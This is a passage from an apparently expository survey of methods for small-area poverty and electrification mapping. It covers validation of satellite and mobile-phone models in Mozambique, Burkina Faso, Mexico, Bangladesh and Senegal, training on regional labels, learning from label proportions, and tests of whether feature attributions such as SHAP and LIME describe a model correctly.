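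Tzavidis and colleagues used provinces to validate small-area estimates in Mozambique, because the survey is reliable at that level. In one experiment, they applied a household-level model to the 2007 census, as if the 2017 census had not taken place. The model underestimated spending in some areas, so its poverty rates were higher than reliable direct estimates, particularly in towns.

Analysts can still disagree about what such a comparison shows. Edochie and colleagues plotted their estimates against direct estimates for regions and concluded that the two aligned well. Corral Rodas noted that most of the points on the same graphs lie above the line of equality, which suggests that the model overestimates poverty. The figures for Burkina Faso partly support this reading. The model's average poverty rate across communes was 50.9%, compared with 48.0% from a model that used the country's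 recent census. But when Edochie and colleagues fitted the same model without survey weights, the average was 45.2%, so the direction of the bias depended on the weighting.

### Holding out whole areas

Analysts often test a predictive model by leaving out a random part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the part left out. If they leave out random households, the neighbours of those households remain in the data, so the test is a poor guide to how well the model predicts areas where the survey interviewed nobody. Leaving out all the respondents in an area tests this better. It can reveal relationships that do not carry over between areas, and it shows how much the estimates depend on local respondents.

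Small-area estimates can match census figures much less closely in areas the survey did not reach. In Burkina Faso, Edochie and colleagues found that the correlation between their satellite-based estimates and the census-based ones was 0.879 in the 234 communes the survey had reached but 0.457 in the 117 it had not. They advise treating estimates for unsampled areas in the other countries with great caution.

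Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, found a smaller drop in accuracy from sampled to unsampled areas. They took censuses from seven African and Asian countries, drew 100 artificial surveys from each, and used satellite data to estimate an index of household assets. The average correlation with the truth was 0.87 in sampled areas and 0.74 in unsampled areas for a standard linear model with area effects, and 0.92 and 0.83 for XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

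With 100 surveys per country, many areas were in the sample in some draws and out of it in others, so Merfeld and colleagues could compare each area with itself. In this comparison, being out of the sample raised the linear model's average error by 0.024 index points, while the simple difference between sampled and unsampled areas was 0.040. For XGBoost the figures were 0.010 and 0.024. Much of the simple difference therefore arose because sampled and unsampled areas are different kinds of places. Surveys select places in proportion to their population, so thinly populated areas are rarely sampled. An analyst who tests a model on held-out sampled areas will tend to underestimate its error in areas that no survey reaches.

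### Repeated sampling from a census

An analyst who finds a 6-point error in one district from a single survey can't tell whether it came from the method or from sampling chance. If a census records the outcome, researchers can draw many artificial surveys from it and apply the method to each. The average error for a district is the method's bias there, and the variance of its estimates across the surveys measures its noise. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus this variance.

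Few censuses allow this for poverty. Merfeld and colleagues could calculate true asset indices in all seven countries, but they had poverty rates only for Malawi and Tanzania. They derived those rates by predicting each household's spending from its assets, so the "true" rates are partly a model's output.

Artificial surveys also have fewer flaws than real ones unless researchers add them on purpose. When Dang and colleagues paired a new survey with an old census, household-level models lost much of their advantage. In one Mexican test, a Fay–Herriot model had a rank correlation of 0.939, and the household-level model had one of 0.935.

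### Coverage of stated intervals

Small-area methods usually report an interval with each estimate. Coverage is the share of areas whose interval contains the truth, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Low coverage means that the stated uncertainty is too small or the estimates are biased. Tarozzi and Deaton used the 2000 Mexican census to simulate poverty mapping and found that the maps were informative but the intervals misrepresented their precision. In the seven-country evaluation, the linear model's intervals contained the truth 78% of the time on average, and XGBoost's 87%.

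Comparing a model's intervals with direct estimates must also allow for the noise in those estimates. A model might have a typical error of 4.3 points and correct intervals of plus or minus 8.5 points. If a new survey has a sampling error of 8.7 points per area, its direct estimates will fall inside the intervals only about 62% of the time, and the model will wrongly look overconfident.

High coverage does not make an estimate useful, because an interval can contain the true value simply by being very wide. In the communes of Burkina Faso without respondents, 97% of the intervals contained the census-based figure, but they typically extended around 30 points on either side of the estimate. The correlation between the estimates and the census-based figures was only 0.457.

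### Circular validation

A check is circular if it compares a model's estimates with figures already used to produce them. Suppose a model has a separate adjustment for each district, chosen to reproduce that district's survey figure. The model will match every district's figure exactly, even if its other features are random numbers. Benchmarked estimates match the benchmark for the same reason.

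Partial circularity is more common and harder to notice. The West African models contained an indicator for every region, which pulls each region's average predicted log spending towards the survey's average. Good agreement with the same survey's regional figures therefore partly results from the models' design. Edochie and colleagues' census-based benchmark in Burkina Faso also used the same survey respondents as the satellite-based estimates. If a commune's respondents were unusually poor, both poverty estimates would be too high, and their agreement would look like accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this is not an ideal test. The unsampled communes do not have this problem, but their benchmark is only a prediction from census characteristics.

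An early study of Bangladesh shows how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on the area and the poverty measure used to test it. In *Mapping poverty using mobile phone and satellite data*, Steele, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017) divided the country into polygons around phone towers, ranging from about 60 metres across in cities to 5 kilometres in the countryside. They averaged the phone, satellite and survey data over each polygon and tested their models on a random 20% of the polygons with survey data. The best national models explained 76% of the variation in a wealth index, 32% in the probability of living on less than $2.50 a day, and 27% in income. In cities, the models for the $2.50 line explained almost none of the variation.

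Because the split was random, a test polygon could lie next to training polygons. The models were designed to use information from neighbouring polygons, so the test measured how well they filled the gaps between surveyed places, which is easier than predicting for a district with no survey.

Steele and colleagues then repeated the predictions for upazilas, or subdistricts, and compared them with earlier small-area estimates of poverty. The correlation for the $2.50 line rose to as high as 0.99. Part of the improvement came from averaging over larger areas. But the poverty probabilities came from a ten-question scorecard developed with a 2010 household survey, which the earlier estimates also used. This shared source does not explain all of the agreement, because the wealth index and income came from other surveys and their correlations with the earlier estimates were still between 0.86 and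 0.96 in absolute value.

None of these figures describes individual subscribers. The operator had linked about 76,000 respondents' reported incomes to their phone records, but Steele and colleagues averaged the incomes over polygons before fitting the models.

### Right on average spending, wrong on poverty

Specialists disagree about the unit-context model because it does well on one target but can do badly on another. Corral Rodas used simulated data, where the truth is known exactly, to investigate why.

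Corral Rodas used 1,000 simulated populations, each with 500,000 households in 100 areas. Each area had 20 clusters of 250 households. Log spending depended on seven household characteristics plus random effects for area, cluster and household. One model used each household's characteristics and explained about 60% of the variation in log spending. A unit-context model used only cluster averages of the same characteristics and explained about 17%. Corral Rodas fitted the models and made the predictions with the same data, so that sampling would not affect the comparison, and calculated poverty rates for 99 poverty lines.

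Both models estimated the average log spending of each area without bias, because the estimated area effects correct the average even when the covariates are weak. The poverty rate also depends on how widely spending varies around the average. If log spending in an area follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $S_g^2$, the share of households below a poverty line $L$ is

$$P_g = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln L-\mu_g}{S_g}\right).$$

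The household-level model reproduced each area's variance almost exactly, but the unit-context model did not.

| Variance of log spending within an area | Lowest | Average over areas | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.632 | 0.826 | 1.119 |
| Model with household characteristics | 0.632 | 0.826 | 1.119 |
| Unit-context model | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.844 |

The unit-context model puts most of the differences between neighbours in the error term. This raises the estimated error variance enough to give the right total variation for the country. But because the model uses the same error variance everywhere, its spending estimates vary too much in areas where households are alike and too little in areas where they differ a lot.

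Suppose two areas both have an average log spending of 3, but the first has the lowest true variance in the table and the second has the highest. If the poverty line is at a log spending of 2, their true poverty rates are 10% and 17%. The unit-context model uses a variance of about 0.83 for both, so it estimates 14% for each. This overestimates poverty in the first area, underestimates it in the second and fails to show that the second is poorer. If the poverty line were at the average, the rate would be 50% whatever the variance, so there would be no bias. With a line above the average, the model would underestimate poverty in the first area and overestimate it in the second. Corral Rodas likewise found that the bias varied with the area and the poverty line, and was smallest where the model's variance happened to match the true one.

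The same problem affects average spending when it is measured in money rather than as a logarithm, because a few rich households raise the average. In the example, the true averages are about 28 and 35 units, but the model estimates about 30 for both.

More respondents would not fix this bias, because they improve the estimate of the area's average but not of its spread. Checking only average log spending would miss the bias. The simulation shows how the bias arises, but its size in a real country depends on how much the spread of spending differs between areas.

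### Why the evaluations disagree

Evidence from Mexico points both ways. Corral Rodas, Himelein Kastelic and colleagues, in *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?*, drew 500 samples from a Mexican survey of about 3.9 million households, which they treated as a census, and found considerable bias in unit-context estimates of poverty. Dang and colleagues found only minor differences between models that use household predictors and models that use village averages. Their 2025 draft gives these average rank correlations with the true poverty rates of Mexican municipalities:

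| Model and predictors | Rescaled weights | Raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Household-level model, with household, village and municipal data | 0.956 | 0.919 |
| Unit-context model, with village and municipal averages | 0.954 | 0.906 |
| Unit-context model, with municipal averages only | 0.934 | 0.865 |
| Fay–Herriot model, with municipal averages | 0.948 | not applicable |

The two columns differ in how the analyst treats survey weights, the number of people each respondent represents. With raw weights, a few very large municipalities dominate the fit, and the model fits their sampling errors. In one round, this reduced the effective number of municipalities from 900 to 85. Rescaling makes the weights in each municipality add up to its number of respondents. Dang and colleagues argue that differences in this step are a major reason for conflicting results in the literature, since raw weights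 hurt the unit-context models most.

Weighting also helps explain the dispute about West Africa. Edochie and colleagues used a method that applies the weights to the coefficients but not to the variances. When Dang and colleagues tried this method on the unit-context model with village averages in Mexico, the mean absolute error rose from 5.5 to 7.2 points, mostly because the model overestimated poverty. Corral Rodas saw bias in the same direction in the West African graphs.

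But unequal weights cannot explain the bias in Corral Rodas's simulation, which did not use them. Merfeld and colleagues note that adding a constant to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation can hide bias. In Mexico, though, the mean absolute errors were also similar, at 5.3 points for the household-level model and 5.5 for the unit-context model with village averages. Any bias from leaving out household characteristics must therefore have been small compared with the other errors.

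The Mexican predictors were also unusually good, because they were village averages of schooling, assets and housing from a census taken at the same time as the survey. Dropping the household characteristics greatly reduced the share of variation explained among households but hardly changed the share explained among municipalities. Satellite images record schooling, assets and housing only indirectly, so the similar results in Mexico don't imply that satellite averages could replace household data. The weak correlation in the unsampled communes of Burkina Faso suggests that they sometimes can't. Merfeld and colleagues used satellite data in their seven-country evaluation, but they modelled averages for small places instead of household outcomes, so their results don't settle the question.

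The evidence on the Fay–Herriot model conflicts too. Corral Rodas recommends it over the unit-context model, but in Burkina Faso it correlated less closely with the census-based estimates than the unit-context model did (0.685 against 0.799 across all communes). That version used raw estimates of sampling variance, some of which can be zero. In Dang and colleagues' smallest samples, using raw variances instead of smoothed ones led to mean absolute errors of 11.5 to 23.7 points. The Burkina Faso comparison therefore probably understates how well the Fay–Herriot model can perform. But even with smoothed variances, the model lost more accuracy than the other methods when samples were small.

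Dang and colleagues conclude that no approach is best everywhere, but that more detailed predictors do no harm if the weights are rescaled. Tzavidis and colleagues found an exception in Mozambique, where satellite averages for whole districts gave smaller errors than averages for fine grid cells, possibly because the fine cells mostly added noise. The unit-context model worked acceptably there, and better than a household-level model that used the outdated census. In the UK it performed poorly, even with local administrative data, and a Fay–Herriot model did substantially better. They could assess the models' performance in the UK because the survey there provided reliable direct estimates for comparison.

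## Training a cell-tower model on regional figures

In the Senegal study, State and colleagues had electrification rates only for communes. Standard machine-learning methods need a target for every unit in the training data, so the researchers had to derive a rate for each tower from the communes around it. This limits what the model could learn about differences between neighbouring towers, and therefore what its attributions can mean.

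### The Senegal electrification model

The phone data were totals of calls, call minutes and text messages between every pair of Sonatel towers in 2013. State and colleagues added them up over the year and built three networks, one for each kind of data. From each network they calculated six features per tower: the traffic inside the tower's area, the outgoing traffic, the incoming traffic, the ratio of outgoing to incoming, and two measures of how central the tower is in the network. This gave 18 features for each of the 1,587 towers.

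The researchers sorted the towers into ten classes by electrification rate, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. A third of the towers fell into the top class, so they removed some of these from the training data. They then trained eight standard models on 70% of the towers, chosen at random, and tested them on the rest. The best was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the class. It predicted the right class for 51.6% of the test towers, whereas always predicting "90–100%" would have been right for about a third. The forest's average error was 0.97 of a class, or about 10 percentage points.

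The forest correctly classified 85.4% of towers in areas with more than 1,000 people per square kilometre, but only 30.1% of the others. State and colleagues conclude that the model is biased with respect to population density. The urban towers were also easier to classify, because they all belonged to the top four classes, while the rural towers were spread over all ten.

State and colleagues then explained the forest's predictions with LIME and SHAP. The forest scores each of ten classes, so SHAP returns ten values per feature, or 180 per tower. A positive value for the top class favors a prediction of high electrification, and one for the bottom class favors low electrification. To compare SHAP with LIME, they averaged the values for whichever class the forest had predicted. These averages show how much a feature contributed to the predicted class, but not whether more texting raises or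 lowers the predicted rate.

Both methods gave text-message features the largest values, especially the numbers of outgoing and incoming texts. The effect was strongest for towers in the top class.

### From communes to towers

A tower's area consists of all the points closer to that tower than to any other. The method for giving each area a rate came from Salat, Schläpfer and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing the impact of electrification on rural attractiveness in Senegal*. They used census answers from about 10% of households, covering some 1.25 million people, to calculate the share with access to the grid or to solar power in each of 552 communes. (The literacy study described earlier divided the country into 431.) A tower whose area lies inside one commune gets that commune's rate. If the area crosses a border, the tower gets a weighted average of the rates of the communes it overlaps.

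The two papers describe the weights differently. State and colleagues weight each commune by the area of the overlap, although they call their processing identical to the earlier paper's. Salat and colleagues weight by population, assuming that people are spread evenly within each commune.

Weighting by area rather than population can greatly change a tower's estimated electrification rate. Suppose a tower's area covers 4 square kilometres of town and 36 of countryside. The town has 2,000 people per square kilometre, 90% of them with electricity, and the countryside has 50 per square kilometre, 10% of them with electricity. The tower's rate is 18% when weighted by area but 75% when weighted by population, because 8,000 of the 9,800 people live in the town.

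Population weights still depend on the assumption of an even spread within communes. Salat and colleagues consider this reasonable because every large and medium-sized town is a commune of its own. Small towns remain a problem because they can share a commune with villages. If a third of a commune's people live in a market town with a rate of 80% and the rest live in villages with a rate of 20%, the commune's rate is 40%, and towers in the town and the villages all get that figure.

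The possible error is smallest where a commune's rate is close to 0% or 100%. If 97% of a commune's people have electricity, a tower that serves a third of them must have a true rate of at least 91%. If the commune's rate is 40%, the same tower's true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Highly electrified cities therefore have more reliable labels than the countryside, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy between urban and rural towers.

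All the accuracy figures measure agreement with these derived labels. In cities, several towers often share a label. *Combining disparate data sources for improved poverty prediction and mapping* counts 121 urban communes, and Salat and colleagues classify 879 of the towers as urban, which is about seven per urban commune. With a random split, many test towers must therefore have shared a commune and a label with training towers. As with the tower polygons in Bangladesh, this is an easier test than predicting for a commune with no towers in the training data.

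### The comparison with night-time lights

Salat and colleagues checked the tower rates against satellite images of night-time lights, and State and colleagues cite this check to support their labels. The images' grid cells measure about one kilometre on each side, according to *A method to estimate population densities and electricity consumption*, so the images could in principle reveal differences inside a commune. Salat and colleagues found that the average brightness around each tower agreed well with the census-based rates.

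However, brightness is a poor measure of how many households have electricity. *Detection of Rural Electrification in Africa using DMSP-OLS Night Lights Imagery* (Min, Gaba and colleagues, 2013) compared images from the same family of satellites with conditions on the ground in Senegal and Mali. The ground data came from surveys of 232 electrified villages, answered mostly by village chiefs, and official records for 899 villages without electricity. Electrified villages were consistently brighter because they had streetlights, but brightness correlated only weakly with household access and use.

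The lights are therefore good evidence that the labels separate electrified towns from dark countryside, but they provide little evidence about whether a rural tower's rate should be 30% or 60%. Agreement across all 1,587 towers could come mostly from the contrast between town and country, since Min and colleagues found that 75% of urban households but only 18% of rural ones had electricity in 2008.

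### Verifying the model with domain knowledge

State and colleagues conclude that the explanations verify the model, meaning that it relies on features "that relate to the predicted outcome, as given by domain knowledge". The domain knowledge here is that texting is associated with electricity. They observe that text-message data are sparse in eastern Senegal, which is also less electrified, and suggest that texting may be connected with electricity, poverty and literacy. Salat and colleagues cite separate work on Senegal that found that rural electrification had a positive effect on digital inclusion.

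The link between texting and electricity is plausible, but the evidence from the east is a pattern between regions in the model's own training data. A forest trained on those data would probably use the pattern, and its attributions confirm that it did. They don't show whether people with electricity text more than their neighbours without it. The sparse data could mean that people in the east send few texts, or that the records there are incomplete. If the records are incomplete, the forest would have learned where data are missing, and the attributions would look the same.

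Electrification also varies with almost everything else that distinguishes rich places from poor ones. Salat and colleagues combined housing quality, education and employment into one indicator for each tower, and its rank correlation with the electrification rate was 0.90. The diversity of each tower's call contacts had a correlation of 0.54 with electrification, but −0.05 once they held the combined indicator fixed. The same control reduced the correlation for one measure of centrality in the call network from 0.50 to 0.31. These results show that a phone feature can predict electrification well while mainly indicating general prosperity. They don't establish what texting reflects, because both features describe calls.

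In an appendix, State and colleagues describe models that used only the daily rhythm of calls, without texts. Their predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.81 of a class on average, compared with 0.97 for the forest. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model differ in other ways too, but it suggests that texts are important to this forest and that a different model could do as well without them.

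The check was worth making to find gross errors, but it was easy to pass. All 18 features measure phone traffic or a tower's place in the network, and someone could have given a reasonable explanation for any of them. State and colleagues call the outcome a first good result, ask for a deeper analysis and warn against using explanation tools blindly.

### What label assignment rewards

Giving every unit in a region the regional figure as its target is called label assignment. State and colleagues did this wherever a commune contained several whole tower areas. Its effect on training is easiest to see with squared error. Let $f_{ig}$ be the prediction for unit $i$ in region $g$, $\bar f_g$ the average prediction in the region, $\bar Y_g$ the regional truth and $n_g$ the number of units. Then

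$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i}(\bar Y_g-f_{ig})^2=(\bar Y_g-\bar f_g)^2+\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i}(f_{ig}-\bar f_g)^2.$$

This follows from writing $\bar Y_g-f_{ig}$ as $(\bar Y_g-\bar f_g)-(f_{ig}-\bar f_g)$ and squaring it. The cross term vanishes, as it did in the covariance split.

The first term on the right is the squared error of the regional average. The second is the variance of the predictions within the region, which does not depend on the outcomes. Training therefore penalizes any difference between the predictions for neighbours, even when the neighbours really differ. In the commune with the market town, a model that correctly predicted 80% for the town and 20% for the villages would have a larger training error than one that predicted 40% for both.

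If individual outcomes were available, the training error would be

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i}(Y_{ig}-f_{ig})^2=(\bar Y_g-\bar f_g)^2+V_g(f)+V_g(Y)-2\,C_g(f,Y),$$

where $V_g$ is the variance within the region and $C_g$ the covariance. The variance of the outcomes does not depend on the model. The covariance does, and it lowers the error when the model predicts higher outcomes for the neighbours who really have them. Label assignment keeps the penalty for differences and loses this reward.

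One alternative is to keep only the first term, $(\bar Y_g-\bar f_g)^2$. The model still makes a prediction for every unit, but training compares only the regional average of those predictions with the true regional figure. This removes the penalty on differences between neighbours, but it adds no information about which neighbour should have the higher prediction.

### Slopes and attributions in the three-region example

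The earlier example with three regions shows what each method learns. Its within-region slope is 2 and its between-region slope is −1. With one feature and a linear model, label assignment amounts to regressing the regional averages of $Y$ on the individual values of $x$. In the notation of the covariance split, its slope is

$$b_{LA}=\frac{B_{xY}}{W_{xx}+B_{xx}}=\lambda\,b_B=\frac{-16}{22}=-\frac{8}{11}.$$

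This estimate equals the neighborhood model's, since both assign the regional outcome to everyone in the region. Fitting the regional averages gives the between-region slope, −1.

| Region | $x$ | True outcome | Regional average | Prediction with label assignment | Prediction with regional fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 | 8.2 | 9 |
| A | 3 | 10 | 8 | 6.7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 7 |
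| B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |

Regional fitting reproduces all three regional averages exactly, while label assignment misses two of them by about half a point. Both methods rank the two neighbours in the wrong order in every region.

The attributions depend on these slopes. The average of $x$ is 4, so the marginal version of SHAP gives the unit with $x=1$ an attribution of +2.2 under label assignment and +3 under regional fitting. A reader could take either number to mean that a low $x$ raised this unit's outcome. In the equation that generated the data, the unit's own low $x$ lowers its outcome by 6 points relative to the average, and its region's low average raises it by 6. Each attribution correctly describes its model, and the one from regional fitting would even pass a comparison with regional truth.

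Label assignment also distorts the comparison between features. In a model with a single feature, it multiplies the between-region slope by $\lambda$, the share of the feature's variation that lies between regions. Suppose two features have the same overall spread and the same between-region slope, and each is used in its own model. If half of the first feature's variation lies between regions but only 5% of the second's does, the first will have attributions ten times as large, regardless of which feature matters more to individuals.

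If the model also has the regional average of $x$ as an input, label assignment makes it rely entirely on features that mark regions. The unit's own $x$ gets a coefficient of 0 and the regional average gets −1, so every unit's own $x$ receives an attribution of zero. Regional fitting can't determine the two coefficients separately, because any pair that adds up to −1 fits the regional averages equally well. If the software is designed to keep coefficients small, as many programs are, both will be near −1/2, and the attributions will reflect that design.

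This can happen even if a phone model does not explicitly include regional averages. Distance to the capital would have the same effect, as would any kind of phone traffic that is scarce in one part of the country. The text-message features in Senegal may have gained importance this way, but measuring the effect would require knowing how much they vary within and between communes.

More flexible models have the same problem. Under squared error, a model with enough flexibility and data learns the average regional rate among units with the same features. In the example, a decision tree trained on the assigned labels would predict 8, 7, 5 and 4 for $x$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Trained on the individual outcomes, it would predict 6, 7, 5 and 6. Similarly, a random forest classifier's votes for a Senegalese tower roughly indicate how often towers with similar traffic had labels in each class.

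### When label assignment predicts better

Label assignment remains popular partly because it works with ordinary software. Regional fitting needs all of a region's units together to calculate their average prediction, which is awkward for programs that process data in small batches. Label assignment can also predict better than regional fitting, even though it penalizes differences between predictions within a region. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens for linear models.

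They assumed independent features and groups of $k$ units formed without regard to the data. Let $\psi$ be the number of units per feature and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and scale the true coefficients so that their squares add up to 1. In large samples, the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients is

$$\text{regional fitting: } \frac{\sigma^2}{\psi/k-1}, \qquad \text{label assignment: } \Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{2-\psi}{k(\psi-1)}\Bigr)+\frac{\sigma^2}{k(\psi-1)}.$$

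Regional fitting is unbiased, but its error grows quickly as the number of groups approaches the number of features. Label assignment has a much smaller variance (the last term) but a large bias. With 10 units per group, 100 units per feature and $\sigma^2=1$, the error is 0.11 for regional fitting and 0.81 for label assignment.

Label assignment is biased because, when groups of $k$ units form at random, only about $1/k$ of a feature's variation lies between groups, which shrinks every coefficient to about $1/k$ of its true size. It can still be the better choice when the data are very noisy. Their formula implies that, with groups of 10 and 100 units per feature, label assignment is better only if the features explain less than about 12% of the variation in individual outcomes. With 20 units per feature, the threshold is about 55%.

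Javanmard and colleagues also proposed a compromise that multiplies the variance penalty by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They tested it on a neural network that predicted house prices in the Boston area from 13 features. The best value of $\rho$ was 0 (pure regional fitting) for groups of 80, 1 (label assignment) for groups of 240, and somewhere between for intermediate sizes. The dataset has only about 500 rows, so groups of 240 leave almost nothing to learn from, and shrinking the predictions towards the average is a sensible precaution. Small attributions from such a model are therefore not a sign that the features hardly matter.

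Label assignment works well when the members of a group have similar outcomes, because the group's average is then close to each member's value. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) presents a procedure for forming such groups when the analyst can choose them. It first fits a model to random groups, then sorts new units by their predicted outcomes, groups similar ones together and obtains the averages of these new groups. After repeated rounds in simulations with groups of up to 64, it predicted as well as a model trained on individual outcomes. With random groups, the predictions got worse as the groups grew.

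Regional fitting instead requires the groups' average features to vary. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error depends on how these averages vary. If they hardly differ in some direction, the data provide little information about the corresponding coefficients. For example, the effect of sex is hard to estimate from districts that are all about half female.

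Researchers using a phone company's map of subscribers can't choose how to group them, because the communes already exist. A commune where everyone has electricity is ideal for label assignment, and one where 40% of people do is close to the worst case.

### Learning from label proportions

Computer scientists call this kind of training "learning from label proportions". Much of the recent interest in it comes from advertising. To protect privacy, systems built by Apple and Google tell advertisers how many people in a group bought something after clicking an advertisement, but not which people.

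The main theoretical results concern how much information is lost when only group averages are known. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under squared error, the number of individuals needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the group size. The number of groups needed therefore stays about the same, so one group average provides roughly as much information as one individual outcome. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other measures of error and to outcomes with more than two classes. By this estimate, rates for 552 communes would provide about as much information as the outcomes of 552 subscribers, even if the operator has records for nine million.

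That would be useful, but both papers assume that the groups form at random, which removes the gap between regional and individual slopes. An older paper, *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014), has similar limits. It shows that a model which predicts group proportions very accurately must also classify most individuals correctly, provided that the units are independent draws and the model gets the overall proportion right. This can fail for real areas, as it did in Palermo, where errors for older and younger voters cancelled out within polling stations.

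Other work replaces random grouping with weaker assumptions. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) assumes that the distribution of features within each class is the same in every group. For phone data, this would mean that people with electricity have the same calling habits in every district, and so do people without it. Better mobile coverage on the coast would violate this assumption.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, allow similar units to end up in the same group, and give regional election results as an example. They still assume that a unit's outcome depends only on its own features:

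$$p(Y_{ig}\mid \text{all features in region } g)=p(Y_{ig}\mid x_{ig}).$$

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023) rely on the same condition in *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*. It serves the same purpose as coarsening at random in ecological inference. Two subscribers with identical phone use must have the same chance of having electricity, even if they live in different districts. In the three-region example, this would require $\gamma=0$.

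Ma and colleagues tested eleven methods on photographs, including a set with ten categories. They formed groups of 16 to 128 pictures and gave each method only each group's category proportions. When they replaced random groups with clusters, the average accuracy of the method from Applebaum and colleagues fell from 35% to 11%, about the same as guessing, while the accuracy of plain regional fitting rose from 80% to 86%. Sorting units into similar groups is therefore not harmful in itself. However, a photograph of a cat shows a cat in any group, so these experiments don't include the contextual effects or confounding by group that make regional data misleading.

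Their own method came first on average, with 84% for random groups and 88% for clusters. It uses the fact that a proportion also determines how many pairs of units share a category. If 3 of 10 households have electricity, for example, 3 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two households with it. The method trains the model to match the shares of such pairs and of larger sets, as well as the simple proportions. This helps with small groups. But in a commune with thousands of subscribers, the predicted share of pairs is almost exactly the square of the average prediction, no matter how the individual predictions vary, so matching the pairs adds practically nothing to matching the average.

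Ma and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which each group consisted of blood cells from one patient. Their method identified 94% of the cells correctly, compared with 77% for regional fitting. But they point out that cells from the same donor may share unobserved physiological influences, and they leave to future work the question of when such methods recover the right individual classifier. A district's position on the electricity grid is the same kind of influence.

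## Whether an attribution describes the model

A ministry with no individual measurements of wealth can still find out how its model treats calls abroad, because it can run the model on any input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for an outcome in the data from the features that influence a model's prediction. An attribution can be right about what influences the prediction even if the model has learned a spurious relationship. In the earlier example with three regions, both trained models ranked neighbours in the wrong order, yet the SHAP values described the models correctly.

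### Changing an input

The most direct check is to set one feature to a reference value, such as its average, and run the model again. For the subscriber who makes 20 calls abroad, reducing the number of calls to the average of 12 lowers the score by 4 points. This matches the SHAP value of +4 because the model is linear.

Other models need more care because features can interact. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is on. When both are on, switching off either one alone changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Switching off both reveals the dependence, so the analyst has to change features in groups as well as individually.

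Another problem is that some phone features are calculated from others. The Senegal model used each tower's outgoing texts, its incoming texts and the ratio of the two. Doubling only the outgoing texts, without updating the ratio, describes a tower that can't exist. The forest will still return a class, but no tower in the training data resembled this one. Someone who wants to know how the model would treat a tower that sends more texts should recalculate the ratio too. Marginal SHAP doesn't do this because it combines values from different towers.

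### Models with known answers

Researchers can test an attribution method on a model whose workings they know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a neural network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. The network's output therefore depends equally on every pixel in a coloured patch and not at all on the background.

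They didn't train the network, because training can produce a network that doesn't work as the designer intended. In a separate experiment, they trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that ignored the centre would have been right about this network, but would have been counted as wrong when compared with the designed data.

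On the hand-built network, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. LIME's accuracy depended on the software that divided the image into patches. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one. It passed the test when the reference had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the reference was black.

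Zhang and colleagues also examined a popular way of scoring attribution methods, in which pixels are inserted or removed in order of their attributions and the change in the prediction is measured. They ranked the methods by three such scores and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answers. The rank correlations were 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours. They fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 when it responded to unfamiliar colours unpredictably, as trained networks often do. A large change in the prediction can therefore result from the unfamiliarity of the edited input rather than the importance of the edited feature.

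Newer tests use tables of features, which are closer to phone data. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small hand-built networks with artificial data, and each pair tests one kind of behaviour. In one network, a yes/no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, much as a normal temperature stops being reassuring if the patient has just taken fever-reducing medicine. The tests revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

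Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find the known answers by removing part of an artificial case and running the model again, so the answers reflect what the model does even if it has learned something unintended. They tested nine methods on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead calculates the correct attributions from the formula that generated its data. It scores methods only on cases that the trained network classified correctly, which makes it more likely that the network and the formula agree. Correct classification does not guarantee this, because the network that ignored the central objects also classified every case correctly.

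These tests are better at exposing faults in a method than at showing that it works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, so a method that passes may still fail on a real phone model.

### Data altered so that the answer is known

Zhou and colleagues had earlier found a way to test attributions on trained networks. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the labels. They then altered the photographs that had been given one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. A network that predicted the new labels well had to be using the alteration.

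Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. At that accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the area that the alteration could affect. SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed 69% there on average, but the area covered 40% of the image on average, so random attributions would have scored 40%. Results also varied with the type of alteration. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text, in which researchers plant telltale words, verify that the model uses them and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top.

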